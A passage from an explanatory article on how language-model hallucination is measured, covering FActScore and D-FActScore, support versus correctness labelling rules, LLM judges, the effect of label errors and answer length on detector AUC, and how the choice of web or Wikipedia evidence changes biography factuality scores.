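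Min and colleagues then used the automatic versions to score 12 language models and a set of human-written biographies, and concluded that all the models were much less factual than people. But the human biographies came from DBpedia, which takes its content from Wikipedia. Wikipedia would support nearly all of their claims, true or not, so the comparison is weak evidence of how accurate human writers are.

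FActScore is still in use. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) reports results on it for models including Gemini 2.5 Flash, and these again show how misleading an unbalanced set can be. Gemini's self-reported confidence had an area under the ROC curve of 0.367, which is worse than guessing, but it scored 0.856 on the precision-recall measure for the positive class, which is apparently much more common than the negative class.

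### True claims that add up to a false biography

Checking claims against Wikipedia can also make a biography look more accurate than it is. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) describe a text by Llama-13b-chat that says Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia has pages on two men of that name, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football figure who died in 1970. Each claim is supported by one of the two pages, so the text gets a FActScore of 100%, although no such person existed.

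The problem arises because FActScore checks each claim separately. Once "Dick Hanley died in 1970" stands alone, nothing connects it to the swimmer in the sentence before. Chiang and Lee's solution, D-FActScore, keeps this connection in three steps:

1. It puts claims into the same group if a reader who knows nothing else would think they are about the same person.
2. It finds the Wikipedia page that best matches each group.
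3. It counts a claim as supported only if that page supports it.

If the swimmer's page is the best match for Hanley, the date of death now fails the check. A text that clearly describes two people isn't penalized, because its claims form two groups, each matched to its own page.

Chiang and Lee tested the measure on names that several people on Wikipedia share. The models did not have to write from memory, as they received five retrieved Wikipedia passages, often about different people. Human annotators evaluated 100 texts from each of three models:

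| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People the text seems to describe | People whose facts it contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Llama scored higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, so each sentence was supported, but it tended to describe different people as if they were one person. ChatGPT usually made clear that it was writing about different people.

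The 16-point gap for Llama is probably much larger than it would be for ordinary names, because Chiang and Lee chose names likely to cause confusion. Their correction also covers only mistaken identity. Neither measure would detect a false "because" between two true claims, since splitting the text into separate claims removes the link between them.

### Labeling claims as true or false

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) instead labeled each claim true or false by hand in FactualBio, a set of claims from generated biographies that accompanies *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. By this standard, the claim about Hibo Wardere's memoir would not count as an error just because Wikipedia doesn't mention the memoir, and Dick Hanley's invented life would not count as accurate just because two pages each supported part of it.

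Labels for whether a claim is true are closer to what most readers want to know, but they are harder to produce than labels for whether a source supports it. A person checking support can stop after reading the chosen source, but a person checking truth has to keep looking if that source doesn't address the claim, and may still find nothing. With only two labels, a claim with no evidence either way must still get one of them. *ElementCheck* (2026), a method for checking long texts, instead evaluates support, refute and not enough information as three separate verdicts.

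## Absent from the reference or false: how the labelling rule changes the result

A benchmark with only two labels needs a rule for claims that the reference neither supports nor contradicts. Many question-answering benchmarks use a program to compare each language model answer with a short reference answer and label it a hallucination or not. Researchers then test hallucination detectors against these labels. The detectors that Valjakka and colleagues reviewed do not take the reference as input, so a different rule can change a detector's score without changing its output.

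### Two rules and four cases

Valjakka and colleagues express the choice as two formulas. Under a support rule, an answer x is a hallucination if the reference R fails to support at least one of its claims:

support(x, R) = 1[∃ c ∈ claims(x) : R ⊭ c]

Under a correctness rule, it is a hallucination only if the reference contradicts a claim, or if a specific claim is false:

correctness(x, R) = 1[∃ c ∈ claims(x) : R ⊨ ¬c, or c is specific and false]

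The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The symbol ∃ means "there is at least one", R ⊨ ¬c means the reference contradicts the claim, and R ⊭ c means only that the reference does not support it. Specific claims include dates, names, numbers and places.

One of the questions in the study asks which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference answer is "Melbourne". Four possible answers show where the rules differ:

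| Answer | Support rule | Correctness rule |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | Not a hallucination | Not a hallucination |
| Melbourne, capital of Victoria | Hallucination | Not a hallucination |
| Melbourne, capital of Queensland | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Sydney | Hallucination | Hallucination |

The two rules give different results only for the correct answer with an added true detail, which is roughly what one of the tested models wrote. Both rules apply to the whole answer, so an answer that gets the city right still fails if it includes the false detail about Queensland. An answer such as "I am not sure" passes both rules because it makes no claim about the river, though it doesn't help the person asking.

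### 900 answers labeled by hand

To find out how often the difference matters, Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions in roughly equal numbers from TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Three small open models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) each answered every question, giving 900 answers.

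One annotator labeled all 900 answers by the correctness rule, comparing each with the reference first and then consulting Wikipedia and other websites if the reference did not settle a specific claim. By these labels, 401 answers were hallucinations and 499 were not. A second annotator independently labeled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271, for a kappa of 0.808. The researchers did not record how many answers the annotators could judge from the reference alone.

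Seven language models then served as judges. One prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicted or did not support, and instructed the judge not to use outside knowledge. Another distinguished "absent from reference" from "contradicted by reference", and instructed the judge to accept correct additions. The table adds up the results for the three answering models and gives the range of kappas across them.

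| Judge | Rule in the prompt | Correct answers flagged (of 499) | Hallucinations missed (of 401) | Kappa with the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Support | 381 (76%) | 4 (1%) | 0.02 to 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | Correctness | 76 (15%) | 47 (12%) | 0.62 to 0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini | Support | 255 (51%) | 15 (4%) | 0.19 to 0.53 |
| GPT-5-mini | Correctness | 58 (12%) | 66 (16%) | 0.63 to 0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Support | 84 (17%) | 43 (11%) | 0.69 to 0.74 |
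| Claude Opus 4.7 | Correctness | 54 (11%) | 58 (14%) | 0.71 to 0.76 |

With the support prompt, GPT-5.4 labeled 297 of Mistral's 300 answers as hallucinations, including 144 of the 147 that the annotator had accepted, so its labels were almost useless for telling which answers were wrong. With the correctness prompt, it was about as good as the other two judges.

Judges predictably agree better with the annotator when they follow the annotator's rule, but the size of the difference and the contrast between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 are more informative. Claude seems to have accepted many true additions even when the prompt told it not to. GPT-5.4 probably did worse because it followed the support rule more literally, but the study can't confirm this because nobody labeled the answers by that rule. Either way, a researcher who gives two strong models the same prompt can get very different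 hallucination rates for the same answers.

The correctness prompt was also longer and included a series of yes-or-no steps, which might have helped in themselves. The researchers therefore wrote a short version of it and a version of the support prompt with similar steps, and ran all four prompts with GPT-5-mini. These are the kappas for all 900 answers:

| Rule | Short prompt | Prompt with steps |
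|---|---|---|
| Support | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Correctness | 0.71 | 0.74 |

The labelling rule made far more difference than the format. The short correctness prompt differs from the short support prompt mainly in its definition of a hallucination, which includes one sentence saying that true information absent from the reference doesn't count as one.

The correctness prompt improved agreement in 19 of the 21 combinations of judge and answering model. Llama-3-8B was the judge in both exceptions. It passed a test of six simple cases, including one with a true addition, but with the correctness prompt it missed 117 of Mistral's 153 hallucinations. Telling a weak judge to accept true additions can apparently lead it to accept false ones too.

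### Testing whether the additions are responsible

An entailment model cannot distinguish true additions to the reference from false ones. Valjakka and colleagues tested one with 11 billion parameters, using the reference as the premise and the answer as the hypothesis. They labeled an answer a hallucination if the probability of entailment was below 0.5. The method wrongly labeled 468 of the 499 correct answers as hallucinations and missed six actual hallucinations. False positives made up 98% to 99% of its errors, depending on the answering model.

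Additions may not explain all of these errors. The premise was often a single word, such as "Melbourne", with no mention of a river. If the model did not also see the question, even the plain sentence "The River Yarra flows through Melbourne" would contain information that its premise lacks.

A more direct test used 140 answers that both annotators had accepted. GPT-5.6 Sol cut each one down to the part that answered the question. It could delete words but not rewrite or reorder them. People who could not see the judge's labels checked the results and rejected two, leaving 138 pairs. The average length fell from 48.4 words to 15.6.

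GPT-5-mini then judged both versions with the support prompt. It flagged 73 of the full answers (52.9%) but 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). The deletions removed 45 false positives and created four. Additions were therefore a major cause of the false positives, though 28 answers were flagged in both versions.

Not all of the deleted material was factual. One answer to a TruthfulQA question about talking animals began "As a helpful and honest AI", and others included general advice. The fall from 52.9% to 23.2% thus came from removing everything but the core answer, and true facts missing from the reference were only part of what was removed.

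### What wrong labels do to a detector's score

Wrong labels also distort the scores of the detectors that researchers test against them. The usual measure is again the area under the ROC curve (AUC), here the chance that a random hallucination scores higher than a random correct answer. Let a be the share of wrong labels among answers labeled hallucinated, and b the share among answers labeled not hallucinated. A researcher who computes the AUC from these labels is in effect drawing one answer from each group and checking which scores higher. There are three possibilities:

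| Labels of the two answers | Probability | Chance that the one labeled hallucinated scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | (1 − a)(1 − b) | True AUC |
| Both wrong | ab | 1 − true AUC |
| One right, one wrong | a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) | 0.5 |

When one label is wrong, the two answers are either both hallucinations or both correct, so the detector does no better than a coin toss. Multiplying each probability by its chance and adding the results gives

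observed AUC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUC − 0.5)

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues proved an equivalent formula in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015). It assumes that label errors are independent of the detector's score within each true class. Among answers that are actually correct, the wrongly labeled ones must have the same distribution of scores as the others, and the same must hold among actual hallucinations.

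GPT-5-mini's labels for Llama-3-8B's answers show how large the effect can be. With the support prompt, it labeled 201 answers hallucinated, 70 of them wrongly, and 99 not hallucinated, three of them wrongly. So a is 0.35, b is 0.03, and 1 − a − b is 0.62. A detector with a true AUC of 0.85 would appear to score

0.5 + 0.62 × 0.35 = 0.72

With the correctness prompt, 15 of 128 and 21 of 172 labels were wrong. Both a and b are then 0.12, and the same detector would appear to score 0.77. The formula gives the following results for other labels of the same 300 answers:

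| Source of the labels | a | b | Observed AUC if the true AUC is 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, support prompt | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, correctness prompt | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, support prompt | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, correctness prompt | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Entailment model | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.63 |

Even the best labels lower this detector's score by about eight points. A perfect detector would score only 0.81 with GPT-5-mini's support labels and 0.88 with its correctness labels, so detectors could appear to stop improving well below 1.

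If the assumption holds, wrong labels shrink the distance of every detector's AUC from 0.5 by the same factor and leave the detectors' order unchanged, as long as 1 − a − b is positive. Menon and colleagues concluded that a method that maximizes AUC on the wrong labels also maximizes it on the right ones. Detectors could then be compared safely within one benchmark, but not between papers that label answers differently. Even within a benchmark, the gaps would be smaller. With GPT-5-mini's support labels, a true gap of 0.10 would shrink to 0.06. A researcher could also estimate a and b from a small sample of human labels and invert the formula to recover the true AUC.

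### When errors and scores both depend on length

The assumption fails if the same property causes label errors and affects the detector's score. True additions make answers longer, so a support rule tends to mislabel long correct answers as hallucinations. A detector that scores long answers higher will then appear to be right about them. In the extreme case, where the labels mark all long answers and no short ones as hallucinations, a detector that only measures length would have an observed AUC of 1, even if length had nothing to do with truth.

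Labels based on ROUGE come close to this. Several studies of detectors label an answer a hallucination if its ROUGE-L score against the reference is below a threshold such as 0.3 or 0.5. ROUGE-L is based on the longest common subsequence, which PARENT also uses. It combines the share of the answer's words in that subsequence with the share of the reference's words. If the reference is one word and an answer of n words contains it, these shares are 1/n and 1, which gives

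ROUGE-L = 2 / (n + 1)

For a one-word reference, every correct answer of six words or more therefore has a ROUGE-L score below 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and the reference is "1813". The answer "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" has 12 words, so it scores 0.15. ROUGE-L also can't distinguish "Melbourne, capital of Victoria" from "Melbourne, capital of Queensland" when the reference is "Melbourne", because both answers contain that word and are equally long.

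Janiak and colleagues tested detectors on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to questions from three collections. They labeled the answers once with ROUGE-L, using a threshold of 0.3, and once with GPT-4o mini as a judge. The largest differences were in Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries:

| Detector | What it measures | AUC with ROUGE labels | AUC with the judge's labels |
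|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | Number of tokens | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | How varied the model's internal representations are | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | Consistency of internal representations across several answers | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | How unpredictable the model found its own words | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | How much the meaning varies across several answers | 0.836 | 0.729 |

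With ROUGE labels, token count scored higher than every other method in the table. Semantic entropy went from last of the five to first when the judge supplied the labels. Perplexity's score dropped by 31%. The paper reports this drop as 45.9% because it divides by the lower score instead of the original.

The formula for independent errors cannot produce this pattern. The judge marked 39.0% of these answers correct, while the ROUGE rule marked only 7.8% correct. If the judge was right, at least a third of the answers that ROUGE labelled hallucinated were correct. Independent errors of that size would have lowered the AUC for answer length from 0.634 to 0.59 or less, but it rose to 0.934.

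Other results also point to length. Eigenscore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, and answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the ROUGE threshold. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, without adding any information, raised the AUC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964.

The distortion is sometimes smaller. Showing the models five short example answers made their answers more like the references, and the gap between the two sets of labels usually narrowed. For Llama's answers, perplexity then had an average AUC of 0.78 with either set. Length remained slightly informative with the judge's labels, since hallucinated answers tended to be longer.

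The judge's labels can also be wrong. In a human check of 200 difficult answers, chosen to feature cases where the two methods disagreed, the judge's agreement with people was 0.72 and ROUGE's was 0.14. These figures don't describe typical cases. The judge's instructions included an example of a correct answer with extra detail, but none of a correct answer with a false detail, so the judge may have accepted answers such as "Melbourne, capital of Queensland", which the correctness rule rejects.

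Valjakka and colleagues found that ROUGE-L erred mostly in the other direction, by missing hallucinations. This is because they used thresholds between 0.03 and 0.07, which agreed best with their human labels, instead of 0.3. A low threshold accepts long correct answers but also long false ones, so adjusting it only trades one kind of error for the other.

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, by Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, proves that, for a broad class of labelling errors that depend on the individual item, a method that learns to rank items well by the wrong labels will also rank them well by the right ones if it has enough data. This result is about training and doesn't guarantee that ranking finished detectors by wrong labels will give the right order.

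### When an unsupported addition is an error

The support rule is still appropriate for some tasks. A person who asks for a summary of a contract wants to know what that contract says, so an added clause is a mistake even if most contracts contain one. Likewise, a system asked to describe Michael Dahlquist's infobox makes a mistake if it adds that he played in Silkworm. Valjakka and colleagues agree that support is often the right standard for summarization and for answers based on retrieved documents. They criticize benchmarks that are meant to measure correctness but use labels based on support.

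Whether to count a statement absent from the reference as an error depends mainly on whether the system was supposed to stay within that text. A summarizer receives the article and has to stick to it, but a model answering a trivia question never sees the reference answer, such as "Melbourne", and isn't told to write only that word.

For WikiBio, the support rule is therefore appropriate when R is the infobox but not when R is the Wikipedia sentence. With the sentence as R, the rule would penalize a system for correctly copying Dahlquist's birthplace from its input, but would accept "Silkworm".

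The support rule also takes less work to apply, and the two rules give similar results where nearly all unsupported additions are false, as in the news summaries that Maynez and colleagues studied. Under the correctness rule, annotators may accept an invented detail that they can neither confirm nor refute.

### From short answers to biographies

Valjakka and colleagues studied short English answers, capped at 128 tokens. Applying their results to biographies is an inference, and some differences suggest that the effect would be smaller there. A Wikipedia article covers far more than a one-word reference, so it is more likely to support a true addition. Of the Llama-3-8B answers that GPT-5-mini flagged with the support prompt, 35% were correct, whereas in the small FActScore audit only 10% of ChatGPT's unsupported claims had support on the web. The first figure counts whole answers and the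 second counts single claims, so they are only roughly comparable.

A biography also contains many more claims, and under the support rule one true detail missing from Wikipedia would get the whole text labelled a hallucination. Scoring claims separately, as FActScore does, reduces this effect, but that detail still gets a different label under each rule. The hand labels in FactualBio follow something close to the correctness rule, so a detector's score on them isn't directly comparable with its score on labels based on Wikipedia support.

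Longer texts are harder to judge even with the right rule. With the correctness prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. They disagreed on 20% to 23% of another 258 answers that were cut off at the length limit. Most biographies are longer than any of these answers, although splitting them into claims may help.

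For biographies, label errors could also depend on how obscure a fact is. Wikipedia is more likely to omit obscure facts about a person, and a language model probably reproduces them less consistently. A detector that measures inconsistency, such as SelfCheckGPT, would then give high scores to some of the true claims that a support rule wrongly labels as hallucinations. Its observed AUC would be higher than the formula predicts, and possibly higher than its true AUC. Neither study tested this, but researchers could check whether true claims that Wikipedia omits receive higher scores than true claims it includes.

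## How the choice of evidence changes a biography's factuality score

Two evaluators can split a biography into the same claims, apply the same labelling rule and still report very different scores if they check the claims against different texts. A person's Wikipedia article supports fewer true claims than the whole web does, and the gap can be wider for one model's biographies than for another's.

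### How missing evidence lowers a score

Let p be the true precision of a biography, meaning the share of its claims that are true. Let c be coverage, the share of those true claims that the evidence supports. Suppose for now that the evidence never supports a false claim. The only supported claims are then the true ones that the evidence covers, so

measured precision = p × c

A model that makes no false claims at all scores c. If two models have the same coverage, both scores shrink by the same factor and the more accurate model still comes first. If coverage differs, the order can change. In this invented example, one model writes detailed biographies full of little-known facts, and the other keeps to the basics:

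| Model | True precision | Coverage | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Plain | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The plain model makes 25 false claims per hundred and the detailed model makes 10, but the plain model gets the higher score. This happens whenever the less accurate model's advantage in coverage (0.60/0.40 = 1.5) is greater than the other model's advantage in accuracy (0.90/0.75 = 1.2).

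Real evidence sometimes supports false claims too, for instance because it contains a mistake or describes someone with the same name. If f is the share of false claims that the evidence supports, then

measured precision = p × c + (1 − p) × f

Adding more texts to the evidence usually raises c, but it can also raise f.

### Why the problem grows as models improve

An unsupported claim is either false or a true claim that the evidence doesn't cover. With f back at zero, the share of unsupported claims that are true is

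p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

The small web audit by Min and colleagues suggests a coverage of about 0.93 for ChatGPT's biographies, if its rate of one true claim in ten applies to everything that the fact-checkers did not label as supported. Keeping coverage at 0.93 and changing only the share of false claims gives these illustrative figures:

| False claims | Unsupported claims | True claims among the unsupported ones |
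|---|---|---|
| 40% | 44% | 10% |
| 10% | 16% | 39% |
| 4% | 11% | 63% |
| 1% | 8% | 87% |

From the first row to the last, false claims drop from 40 per hundred to one, while true claims wrongly flagged rise from about four to seven. An evaluator who treats unsupported claims as hallucinations is therefore right about most of the claims flagged for the first model, but wrong about most of those flagged for the last.

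The first row is close to the ChatGPT of 2023. The last row resembles the GPT-5 family's more recent result on LongFact, a set of questions that ask for long answers about people, places and concepts. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) notes that the family's hallucination rate on LongFact fell to around 1%, and cites this as a reason for building a harder benchmark.

That figure comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). According to the card's charts, gpt-5-thinking without web browsing had average hallucination rates of 1.1% and 1.4% on the two halves of LongFact and 3.7% on FActScore's biography prompts. When the model could search the web while writing, its rate on the biography prompts was 1.0%.

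OpenAI got these rates by having another model, o3, list the relevant claims in each answer and check each one with up to three web searches. o3 could mark a claim true, false or unsure. Because OpenAI describes the results as error rates, the "unsure" claims presumably don't count as hallucinations. If an evaluator had instead flagged every claim that a reference with a coverage of 0.93 failed to support, a model with 3.7% false claims would have appeared to hallucinate in about 10% of its claims, and nearly two-thirds of the flagged claims would have been true.

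The 1% figure is uncertain. A similar grader for ordinary ChatGPT conversations agreed with people on only 75% of claims, although OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. LongFact's topics are also unusually well documented online. On HalluHard's own questions, which cover law, research, medicine and programming, the best configuration had a hallucination rate of about 30%. Those questions mostly require the model to cite its sources, and a claim fails if the cited source doesn't support it.

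### Checking claims against the web

One way to raise coverage is to search the whole web. According to Fan and colleagues, most researchers who do this use SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), introduced with LongFact. A language model splits the answer into claims. For each claim, it writes a Google query, then uses the short snippets that Google returns to write the next query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim.

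Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) proposed a simpler method, VeriScore, which ignores opinions, advice and other unverifiable content and uses each remaining claim as a search query. A language model then compares the claim with the titles and snippets of up to ten results.

To see how well this works, three annotators judged 320 claims from eight kinds of text, including biographies, using the search results as evidence:

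| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 2.8% |
| Inconclusive | 135 | 42% |

Of the 144 claims without support, only nine contradicted the search results, so Song and colleagues merged contradicted and inconclusive claims into one category, "unsupported". The search results usually neither confirmed nor contradicted a claim with that label. One example is the claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. No search result mentioned both the tigers and the period, and the researchers found no evidence for or against the claim even after an extensive search of their own.

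Biographies may do better than this because their claims are shorter. FActScore's biographical claims average seven words, compared with 12 for claims in answers to general questions. Longer claims are harder to confirm because the evidence has to connect all their parts.

Relying on snippets is another weakness of SAFE. Fan and colleagues point out that the supporting passage may be in a table, in a footnote or further down the page, so SAFE can reject a true claim. It can also accept a false one if the snippet is ambiguous. Their judge downloads whole pages and PDFs. On about 120 claims about research papers, it agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time about whether the source supported the content, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. The difference is about seven claims, so it could be partly due to chance.

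A single study can treat claims without evidence in different ways. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model during training if nothing in its answer contradicted the retrieved web pages. But when they evaluated its biographies, they counted a claim as correct only if the retrieved text supported it. A true claim missing from the retrieved text was therefore not penalized in training but raised the model's reported hallucination rate.

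### The same biographies checked against two kinds of evidence

The most direct test of how much the evidence matters is in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), which compares five training methods meant to make language models more factual (FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH). The researchers applied each method to the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and had the base model and the five trained versions write biographies from FActScore's prompts.

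For biographies of 489 people, VeriScore first checked every claim against ten web search results. The researchers then kept the claims and the verifier but replaced the search results with passages from each person's article in a 2023 copy of English Wikipedia.

For the base model, precision fell from 0.351 to 0.140, and the average number of supported claims per biography fell from 12.0 to 5.5. Precision fell by about 20 percentage points for every version that wrote at length. The training methods made much less difference, since the precision of these versions with web evidence ranged only from 0.281 to 0.351.

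The order changed as well. With web evidence, FactGRPO (0.342) and FLAME (0.338) scored slightly below the base model. With Wikipedia as evidence, both scored above it, and FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant. FactGRPO therefore appeared to make biographies more precise only when Wikipedia was the evidence. The formula predicts this kind of reversal when coverage differs between models, but Amatya and colleagues did not measure true precision, so they could not show which order was right.

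KnowRL scored significantly below the base model with either kind of evidence. FAITH had the highest precision with both, but only because it answered in a few words, averaging 0.6 claims per biography.

The two kinds of evidence led to the same verdict for 72.9% of the base model's claims. Together with the averages above, this makes it possible to estimate what happened to the 27.6 claims in a typical biography:

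| | Article supports the claim | Article does not |
|---|---|---|
| Web supports the claim | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Web does not | 0.5 | 15.1 |

The Wikipedia article supported about two-fifths of the claims that the web supported, matching the overall figure in the paper. The web supported nearly all of the claims that the article did. If a claim were true exactly when the web supported it, the article would cover about 0.4 of the true claims, far below the 0.93 suggested by the earlier audit.

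### Why the article supported so few claims

Some of the seven claims that only the web supported are probably in the article after all. The verifier received only 25-word passages from the article, selected by BM25, which ranks texts by the words they share with a query. This selection can easily miss evidence that uses different words from the query or is spread over several sentences.

Other studies suggest that this is a serious problem. Min and colleagues examined 30 mistakes by one of their automatic checkers and found that in 70% of cases the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) used BM25 to search the body of Wikipedia biographies for sentences that support claims in the opening section. The ten highest-ranked sentences included only 66% of the supporting sentences. The tasks differ, so this percentage can't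 be used to correct the result, but it suggests that a coverage of 0.4 is too low.

The evidence was also narrower than in the original FActScore study, where fact-checkers could consult all of English Wikipedia, not only the person's own article. The evidence left out anything added to Wikipedia after 2023.

Another possible reason is that VeriScore accepts claims it should reject, for instance because the web results describe a different person with the same name. To check this, two of the researchers independently labeled 300 claims from the biographies and from answers to other questions, without seeing the automatic verdicts. They treated evidence about a namesake as no evidence. Among the claims on which they agreed, they confirmed 97% of those that VeriScore had accepted, so wrongly accepted claims are unlikely to be the main reason.

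They confirmed only 65% of VeriScore's rejections. In the other 35%, the search results did support the claim, but the verifier had failed to recognize it. If both rates held for all the base model's claims, the share with web support would rise from 43% to about 62%. (The 43% is higher than the reported precision of 0.351, which averages over biographies instead of claims.)

The verdicts based on Wikipedia also contained errors. The researchers confirmed 76% of the acceptances and 78% of the rejections. The same correction would raise the share of claims with Wikipedia support from 20% to about 33%. These corrections are rough because the sample had equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, and the annotators agreed with each other on only 78% of the web verdicts. Still, a gap of nearly 30 points remains after the corrections, so the verifier's mistakes don't explain the gap.

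The audit cannot show how much of that gap is due to poor retrieval, because the annotators saw only the retrieved passages, not the full article. Having the verifier read each full article would help separate poor retrieval from real omissions. Until then, the result strongly supports the claim that changing the evidence can change a score and a ranking, but it is weak evidence of how much Wikipedia leaves out.

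### True claims that have nothing to do with the person

Web evidence supports true statements about any subject, a weakness that the person's own article mostly lacks. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one version of FactGRPO wrote that it had no information about him. It then explained that garden designers take climate and soil into account, and named three famous ones. Asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, it wrote mostly about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa. A web search confirms most of these statements, so they raise the score even though they don't help the reader.

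When Amatya and colleagues had a language model remove irrelevant claims, precision fell by four to seven points for the versions that wrote long biographies. The base model's supported claims fell from 12.0 to 10.6 per biography, so irrelevant claims can account for about 1.4, or a fifth, of the seven claims that only the web supported. This estimate is probably too high, because annotators agreed with only 55% of the removals in the audit.

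Such claims can affect training too. With S for the number of supported claims and T for the number of all claims, the main part of FactGRPO's reward is

S / (1 + T)

The answer about Diego Suarez scored 0.93 on this measure, close to the maximum of 1. FactGRPO's separate relevance term can add at most 0.1.

OpenAI's grader is supposed to list only relevant claims, each only once. But its instructions loosely define a relevant claim as one whose subject is "related to any subject present in the prompt", which could include general remarks about garden designers.

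VeriScore's full score, F1@K, combines precision with a measure of recall so that very short answers don't win:

recall = min(S / K, 1)

K is the number of supported claims needed for full recall, usually the median number of claims in the answers to a set of prompts. At K = 20, FAITH scores about 0.04 on biographies and the base model scores 0.37. But irrelevant claims also count toward S, and K depends on which models are compared. When Amatya and colleagues raised K from 5 to 29, the base model's score on the same biographies fell from 0.442 to 0.331.

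### Whether Wikipedia is itself supported

Evaluators who use Wikipedia as the reference usually take its articles as given. Walden and colleagues tested whether the articles' own claims are supported. Their dataset, PeopleProfiles, covers 1,485 biographies, including those of everyone in the original FActScore study. Wikipedia's guidelines state that an article's opening section should not contain significant information missing from the body, and that important claims in the body need citations. The researchers therefore checked claims in the opening section against the body, and claims in the body against their cited sources when those were freely available online.

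In the analyzed part of the dataset, the article body did not support 19.3% of the claims in the opening sections. Many of these were dates and places of birth and death, which often appear nowhere else in the text. The cited sources did not support 26.5% of the claims in the body. Only 18% of the opening claims could be traced through the body to a cited source, mostly because the supporting sentences in the body had no citations.

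These claims may well be true. An editor may have relied on a book or a source cited in a neighboring sentence, and the study did not check either. The missing birth dates still matter for biography benchmarks, because a correct date of birth can look like a hallucination if a program selects passages from an article and leaves out the opening.

The labels also come from a language model, GPT-4o-mini. It selected up to three sentences of evidence for each claim and rated the support from −1 to 1. Claims rated zero or below counted as unsupported. In a pilot with 160 claims, human annotators agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.54), and agreement rose to 0.65 when the model's ratings were included. The model was about as consistent with the annotators as they were with each other. But the pilot covered only body claims, so it did not directly test the 19.3% figure.

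Wikipedia can also contradict itself, although FActScore assumes that its knowledge source does not. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) took 700 random facts from the November 2024 English Wikipedia and used a language model to search the rest of the encyclopedia for conflicting statements. The model flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed conflicts for 23 of them, or 3.3% of the 700 (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%). The true rate could be higher because the search may have missed some conflicts.

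The researchers describe one conflict involving François de Bourbon-Montpensier, the first Duke of Châtellerault. In the article on the title, a table dates its creation to 1492, which is actually the year he was born, while the text gives the correct date of 1515. If an evaluator retrieved the table, the wrong date could appear supported and the right one contradicted. The verdict would therefore depend on which passage the evaluator retrieved.

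Semnani and colleagues found the same problem in FEVEROUS, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia. Of the claims that the dataset labels as supported, 7.3% contradict at least one other Wikipedia passage. Errors of this size hardly mattered when 40% of a model's claims were false. For a model with a true error rate near 1%, conflicts within the reference text could outnumber the model's mistakes.
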